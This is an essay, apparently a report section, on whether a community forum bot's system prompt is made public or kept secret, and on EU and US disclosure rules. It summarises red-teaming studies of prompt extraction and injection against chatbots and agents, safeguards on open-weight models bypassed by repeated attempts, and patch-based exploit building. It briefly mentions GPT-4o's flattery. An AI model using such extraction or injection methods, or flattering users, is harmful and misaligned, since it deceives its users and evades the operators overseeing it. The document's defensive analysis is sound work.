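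There seems to be no published figure for how much a full prompt improves an attacker's chances against a community bot. The nearest measurement is in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), where knowing the names of the user and the model raised attack success by 4.1% and guessing them wrongly lowered it slightly. A full prompt reveals much more than those two names, so it could well help an attacker more.

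An attacker's persistence makes a much larger difference. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed attack texts succeeded on at most 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could try up to 64 times and revise the text in response to the agent, the success rate rose to 31% against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least resistant. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards within ten attempts about half the time.

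Those figures don't isolate the effect of knowing the prompt, but they fit *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, in which the security organisation OWASP warns operators not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. A fuller Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, explains that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the system and watching the results.

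Disclosing both the model and the prompt gives attackers a real advantage. They can build the same reference copy that honest members use for testing and practise on it as often as they like. If the prompt were secret, they would have to do more of that practice on the forum, where somebody might notice their strange messages.

The administrators can reduce the damage by restricting what the bot can do. If it can only post replies, an attacker may trick it into giving bad advice but can't use it to delete the care guides. A model that better resists manipulation also helps, especially against attempts to make the bot take harmful actions. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks when the goal was to influence an answer, but on only 8% when it was to change something in an application.

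### How well do hidden prompts stay hidden?

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models on OpenRouter a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent guided by a researcher then tried to extract the code from each model and succeeded with 296 of them (82%). An attempt counted as a success only if a reply contained the exact code, and the team's software hid the code from the attacking agent, so guesses and made-up codes can't explain the result.

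The 82% is the share of models that leaked the code at least once, and doesn't measure how often each would leak it. Of the other 67 models, the team discarded 17 and listed 50 as pending, so it doesn't claim that any of them is secure. Extracting a short code also doesn't prove that an attacker could recover a ten-page prompt word for word.

Zheng and colleagues tried to recover whole prompts from 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts each, and report success with all 41. They didn't have the true prompts to compare with, so they counted a success when the answers from repeated attempts had an average similarity in meaning of at least 0.7. This is much weaker evidence than an exact match with the true prompt, because a model can invent the same plausible instructions twice. The team reached the models through OpenRouter rather than through finished products, so some may have had no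 system prompt to recover. About 27% of the models named the wrong developer, which suggests that at least part of their output came from training.

The team could check one recovered prompt against real text, because other people had extracted the instructions for a helper agent in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code from the program's files. The recovered version scored 0.94 for similarity. In a separate test on four models with known prompts, an order not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6.0%, while a warning that described the usual kinds of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

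The closest evidence on bots that amateurs configure is a study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people set up inside ChatGPT with their own instructions. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), cited by Serpa and colleagues, found 92.2% of them vulnerable to prompt extraction.

Keeping the prompt secret probably still stops a vandal who gives up after one refusal. It does little against anyone more determined, since Zheng and colleagues extracted prompts in fewer than five turns on average, even from closed models. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps the prompt from members who respect the operator's wishes, the people disclosure is meant to serve.

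### Moderation rules, proprietary work and private facts

A moderation bot's prompt is harder to publish than a helper bot's, because spammers can use it to avoid detection. Suppose a forum's bot removes links posted by accounts less than a week old. A spammer who reads this in the prompt will wait until the account is old enough. Communities usually publish their rules so that members can follow them, but they don't usually publish the signs moderators use to recognise spammers.

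The administrators can make the same division. They can publish the rule against advertising and what the bot may do about it, and move the test for new accounts into a filter outside the prompt. Serpa and colleagues also recommend enforcing critical behaviour outside the model, though their reason is that users can't talk their way past a fixed check. The filter would also remove links from honest newcomers, and because it is secret, members couldn't see why. They should at least know that it exists and how to appeal.

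Copying matters more to a company whose product is mostly a prompt, or to a freelancer who sets up bots for many servers, than to a forum. An aquarium forum loses very little if another forum copies its prompt's line about shrimp. Even companies have gained little protection from keeping prompts secret, as the public collections of leaked prompts show.

Privacy is the best reason to withhold part of a prompt. A moderator might add a line telling the bot to ignore a member who has harassed someone, or to avoid the subject of someone's bereavement. Publishing such a line would hurt people who never agreed to it. But hiding the prompt wouldn't reliably protect them, since a curious member may be able to get the bot to reveal the line.

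Moving the fact to the bot's memory or a searchable database doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also extract what an agent comes across while doing a task, as the title of *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* indicates. It is safer to keep the fact away from the model. For example, the harness can drop messages from a blocked account without telling the model why. If a private line has to stay in the prompt, the administrators can black it out in the public copy and leave the gap visible.

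### Auditors who read prompts in confidence

Lin and colleagues, who audited the prompts of 88 commercial products, think companies have a partly legitimate case for secrecy and propose a compromise. Before a product goes live, its developer would submit the prompt to independent auditors, who would check it against standard criteria such as manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. If the prompt passed, it could earn a certificate. If it failed, the developer would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix it. The public would see whether a product was certified but would not see the prompt.

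Professional auditors would read the whole prompt, which few members do. They might also judge it fairly consistently. Before Lin and colleagues' audit, its annotators all labelled the same 20 passages and reached an agreement score of 0.933, although the sample was small.

However, auditors would be looking for general faults. A stranger checking the aquarium prompt for manipulation would have no reason to notice if the line about shrimp disappeared, but a shrimp keeper would. A certificate also covers only the text the auditors saw, so a review before launch would not have covered any of the changes xAI made to Grok's prompt in July 2025.

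Members would also have to trust the auditors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that auditing often lacks clear, enforceable standards and that auditors may need oversight themselves. Their study would have needed the companies' cooperation if every company had managed to keep its prompt confidential.

| | Full publication | Confidential audit | Publication with a few audited gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
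| Who can check the text | Anyone | The auditors | Anyone for most of it, reviewers for the gaps |
| Whom members must trust | The operator, to post the live text | The operator, to submit the live text, and the auditors | The operator, and the reviewers for the gaps |
| When somebody can notice a change | As soon as the operator updates the public copy | At the next audit | At once for the public text, at the next review for the gaps |

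A small forum can't pay professional auditors, but if it has good reason to withhold a few lines of its prompt, two trusted members could read the full text in confidence while everyone else reads a redacted version. The administrators could also publish a hash of the full text, computed with a secret random string as described earlier. In a later dispute, the reviewers could use the hash to check whether the text they were given was the one they had approved.

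### Releasing weights and using released weights

A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options by releasing the weights. Copies spread to private machines that nobody monitors, and people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the task a few times got past this.

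The developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). During the delay, Z.ai tested the model further, strengthened its controls and gave access only to selected security partners.

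Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because a gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face is also an AI company with unusual expertise, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would fare.

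This debate has little bearing on a forum that chooses a model whose weights are already public. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 whether or not the aquarium bot runs on it. The forum would add to the risk if it trained the model further and released the result, or if it gave the bot dangerous tools. Using the model might also encourage the developer to release another, but one forum has very little influence on that decision.

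The burden on the forum itself is mostly practical. Whoever runs an open model becomes responsible for security, software updates and compliance, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The aquarium administrators rent from a host, which does some of this work, but they still have to choose a model and decide when to replace it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

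A community that insists on an open-weight model also gives up some capability. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Later estimates are close to this. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reported that in September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models and may be biased towards a small gap, so its agreement with Epoch AI's figure is reassuring.

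The newest data run to 3 December 2026 and come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open releases. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his finding that open models are mostly two to six months behind closed ones on the day they are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. The lag is smallest on release day and grows until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days.

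Open models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, and AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This lag benefits everyone else by giving defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

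The four-month figure applies to the largest open models, which few communities can run themselves. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 below. A forum that wants volunteers to test its bot at home therefore gives up more than four months of progress. Epoch AI estimated earlier, in August 2025, that models that fit on consumer hardware lagged by a year or less. The lag may not matter much for a bot that mostly looks things up in a care guide, but the administrators should test that with their own questions.

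### Fixed versions and urgent repairs

Pinning a prompt lets members know what they are testing, but this causes a problem when the bot is doing harm. Suppose a member discovers that a phrase makes the aquarium bot recommend ten times the safe dose of copper. If the administrators announce the fault and invite comments for a week, anyone who reads the announcement can try the phrase. If they fix it silently, members can no longer rely on the pin.

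Neumann and colleagues recount that when GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI updated its system prompt to reduce the problem quickly.

Software developers often fix a flaw before they explain it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that it ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. AI has made early disclosure riskier because a published fix shows where the flaw was, and models can use it to build an exploit. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

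A community bot needs a much shorter delay. Firefox runs on many computers, and each stays vulnerable until its owner updates it. The aquarium bot runs in one place, so a successful fix protects every member at once. The administrators need a few days to check that the fix works. They would have reason to wait longer only if other communities used the same bot and needed time to fix theirs.

A workable rule would let the administrators make an immediate change to stop harm, on four conditions:

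- Within an hour, they post that they have made an emergency change, with the time, a new version number and a hash of the new prompt. They don't have to describe the fault yet.
- The change may only restrict the bot, for example by switching off a tool or a topic. Anything that gives it new powers has to wait for the normal procedure.
- Within seven days, they publish the full text and the reason. Only somebody outside the operating team can extend this deadline.
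- Within 14 days, members approve the change or the administrators propose a different one. The restriction stays in place until then, so that a missed vote doesn't bring the fault back.

The exact deadlines matter less than agreeing on them before an emergency. Without the second condition, an operator could call any unpopular change urgent.

A fault in the weights takes longer to repair. The provider of a closed model can correct the fault centrally. The forum's copy of an open model stays the same, so members can repeat their tests, but the developer can't repair it. The administrators can block the affected topic at once under the emergency rule. Replacing the model could change the bot's replies on every subject, so the administrators should give notice and let members test the new model first.

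On that Saturday night, the administrators would have the harness block all copper doses and refer members to the label on the bottle. They would also contact the members who had received the bad dose, without waiting for the explanation, and post that version 5 had replaced version 4. They would spend the next few days trying other wordings of the phrase. By the following Saturday, they would publish the phrase, the new text and the number of members affected.

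## What do current rules require operators and developers to disclose?

The aquarium forum's administrators set those deadlines themselves, and nobody outside the forum would enforce them. AI laws do require "transparency", but the word covers at least three things. A chatbot's provider may have to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A model's developer may have to document it, mostly for regulators and for companies that build on it. In a few settings, a company may also show its system prompt to a government buyer or a safety evaluator, but the public usually doesn't see it.

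### Saying that an agent is an AI

The European Union's AI Act contains the disclosure duty most likely to affect a community bot. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's interpretation in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must be clear and reach people by their first interaction. A provider can omit it if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were talking to an AI.

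The duty covers bots that answer people, and the guidelines' examples include social-media bots and coding agents. It doesn't cover spam filters, because people can't hold an exchange with them. For the same reason, it probably doesn't cover a moderation bot that silently removes posts, although such a bot may affect members more than a helper bot does.

European users who message the bot directly need a notice, but users don't need one when a PETSc developer properly checks the bot's draft and sends it, because they are then corresponding with the developer.

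In its guidelines, the European Commission adds that agents must disclose the person on whose behalf they act. This rule did not yet apply when the agent MJ Rathbun approached Matplotlib in February 2026, but on the Commission's reading, a similar agent would now have to tell a project's maintainers whom it was working for. The Commission may be going beyond the law, because Article 50(1) mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

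An operator can satisfy Article 50(1) with a label such as "AI assistant", without naming the model or publishing any of the prompt.

### Is a volunteer operator covered?

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The provider must give the notice, so whether the aquarium administrators are providers matters more than whether they are deployers.

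The forum's administrators are probably providers. They didn't train the model, but they combined it with a harness, search and a prompt, and they run the result under the forum's name. The definition includes individuals and applies even if they charge nothing. If the administrators had switched on a company's ready-made bot, the company would be the provider. The answer is less clear if they gave a ready-made bot a new prompt. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing one, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. Rewriting the prompt is a smaller change, and a court might not treat it the same way.

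Whether a volunteer is a deployer depends partly on money. The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, an activity is professional if it regularly brings the person an economic benefit or is part of their business, trade or freelance work. An administrator who earns nothing from the forum is therefore probably not a deployer, while one who takes monthly payments from a medicine seller probably is. Because the exemption covers only individuals, a registered fishkeeping association can't use it.

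The unpaid administrator may not be exempt, because the use must be "purely personal" as well as non-professional. The Commission's examples include students who use AI for homework and people who make deepfakes of their own household. They also include people who post deepfakes on social media, so a large audience doesn't rule out the exemption. But none of these examples involves running a service that hundreds of strangers rely on for advice.

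The exemption would save a volunteer little work in any case. It removes only the duties of deployers, so a volunteer who is also a provider must still give the notice. Under Article 50, deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest and that no responsible person has reviewed. They must also tell people about systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. A reply about one member's sick fish is unlikely to trigger any of these duties, but a summary of a new law on importing fish might need a label if the bot published it without human review.

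The Act can also apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, though incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough. An American forum with an active European section would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen European use.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the authorities can take the size of a small business into account. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to these authorities about a suspected breach. A member could therefore report a bot that posed as a human, but couldn't use Article 50 to demand its prompt.

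### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act just before Article 50 took effect. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its main delays are to the rules for high-risk systems, which almost certainly don't include a fishkeeping bot. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

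The amendments delayed only Article 50(2), which requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. As the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the amendments did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. As of December 2026, both duties therefore apply to old and new systems.

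Marking may be the hardest of these duties for a small forum. Source code is exempt, so a coding agent's patch needs no mark, but the aquarium bot writes ordinary text. The administrators can't easily build a text watermark, so they would have to rely on the host or the model's developer. The Commission encourages model developers to provide marking, but Article 50 doesn't require it of those who supply only the model. Authorities also have to consider cost and technical feasibility.

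A watermark that the host adds to comply with the law may also make the bot fail when members compare it with a reference copy, even if the host is running the model it claims to run. Volunteers should therefore ask the host about watermarking before accusing it of swapping the model.

In July the Commission approved only the content of its guidelines. They would apply once it had formally adopted all the language versions, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. They have presumably taken effect, though Article 50 itself never depended on their adoption.

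### Documenting a model

The Act's documentation duties apply to the developers of general-purpose models. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* distinguishes Article 50, which applies to systems such as chatbots, from Article 53, which applies to the models underneath. Writing a prompt and a harness doesn't make the aquarium administrators responsible for the model. Further training could, but the Commission's guidance sets the threshold at about a third of the original training computation, which no hobby forum could afford.

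Article 53 requires a developer to do four things:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request
- give information about the model to those who build systems on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Only the summary has to be public. It describes the main datasets and lists the web domains that supplied the most text. A member could check whether a large medicine seller's site was on the list, but she couldn't search the training text for praise of the seller's copper treatment.

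Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. An open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. Developers who qualify still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A model that uses 52 billion parameters at a time, as Mistral Large 4 does, would reach the threshold after

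$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 52\times10^{9}} \approx 3.2\times10^{13}$$

tokens, or about 32 trillion. A model with 14 billion parameters, all of them active, would need about 119 trillion. The developers of models small enough for members to run at home can therefore usually claim the exemption if they choose a suitable licence.

A forum that builds its bot on a closed model has a legal right to some documentation from the developer. Slightly perversely, a forum that uses an exempt open model gets the weights but has no such right, so it depends on whatever documentation the developer chose to publish.

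### Where rules mention system prompts

Neumann and colleagues searched for policy documents that address system prompts and found only eight: three from the UK, two from the US, and one each from Australia, Singapore and the EU. Most guide governments' own AI projects or deal with security and testing. For example, the UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* asks public-sector teams to document their system prompts. By their descriptions, none of the eight requires the operator of a community bot to publish its prompt. The search was not exhaustive, so it could have missed a national or local rule.

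The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it write a "model specification", which includes the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, their order of priority and the topics it should refuse. Evaluators receive this document to compare the model's behaviour with it. The chapter covers the developer's own system prompt, so it doesn't apply to version 4 of the aquarium prompt. It also doesn't require version numbers or a change log, and an evaluator's copy can go out of date, as a forum's can.

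The US rules apply to federal purchasing. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, July 2025), lets agencies buy only large language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet part of this requirement by disclosing such judgements in the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so it can comply without revealing the prompt.

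The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources that help users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Model cards usually leave out the system prompt, so these minimum documents will rarely include it.

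An agency that wants more information can ask the vendor for the prompt and details of content filters. If the vendor resells someone else's model, the agency can ask which prompts, filters or further training the vendor added. A community operator who builds on someone else's model makes similar additions, but members have no comparable right to ask about them.

The order tells the Office of Management and Budget to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights "where practicable", and the office's memo gives agencies the same instruction. Agencies don't have to apply the memo to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, though they should check such models before using them.

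Unlike most voluntary disclosure, the purchasing rules have consequences. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies can also accept a prompt as evidence without testing whether the model follows it, which is part of the "false sense of control" that Neumann and colleagues warn about.

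If a federal fisheries agency bought a bot like the forum's, its officials could ask for the prompt and check it for the shrimp line. Neither the order nor the memo would require them to publish what they received, and the order gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. It does not cover a bot that a private forum runs for its own members.

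### Platform rules for bots

Platforms can set rules for volunteers these laws don't cover and enforce them by closing accounts. Discord has long required automated accounts to be registered as bots, which it labels for other users, and it forbids automating a personal account. Its developer terms also require a privacy policy that explains what data the bot collects. Members of a Discord server can therefore usually tell that an account is automated and find out what happens to their messages, but Discord doesn't require the operator to publish the prompt.

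GitHub's terms have for years allowed "machine accounts" if a human sets up the account, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. Under those terms, a person was responsible to GitHub for the agent MJ Rathbun even while its operator stayed anonymous. The terms didn't require that person to identify themselves to Matplotlib's maintainers or show them the agent's instructions. Wikipedia requires more disclosure, since a bot's account page must name its operator.

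### The rules applied to the aquarium bot

Neither the AI Act nor the US order requires the aquarium administrators to publish their prompt. Discord's and GitHub's rules wouldn't require it either if the bot ran there. The table assumes the administrators are unpaid individuals in the EU who run the bot on their own forum with an open-weight model.

| Rule, as of December 2026 | Who owes it | Who receives the information | Duty to publish version 4 |
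|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, notice that the bot is an AI | Probably the administrators, as providers | Anyone who talks to the bot | None |
| AI Act, machine-readable marks | Probably the administrators, who would need technical help | Anyone with software that detects the mark | None |
| AI Act, labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text | Probably nobody, unless the administrators count as deployers and the bot publishes such content | Readers | None |
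| AI Act, model documentation | The model's developer, with fewer duties if the open-source exemption applies | Regulators and those who build on the model; the public gets the training summary | None |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers who have signed it and whose models pose systemic risk | Evaluators | None; it covers the developer's own prompt |
| US order and budget office memo | Nobody, because no federal agency is buying the bot | Federal agencies | None |
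| Discord's and GitHub's rules | Nobody, because the bot runs on the forum's own site | The platform and, in part, its users | None |
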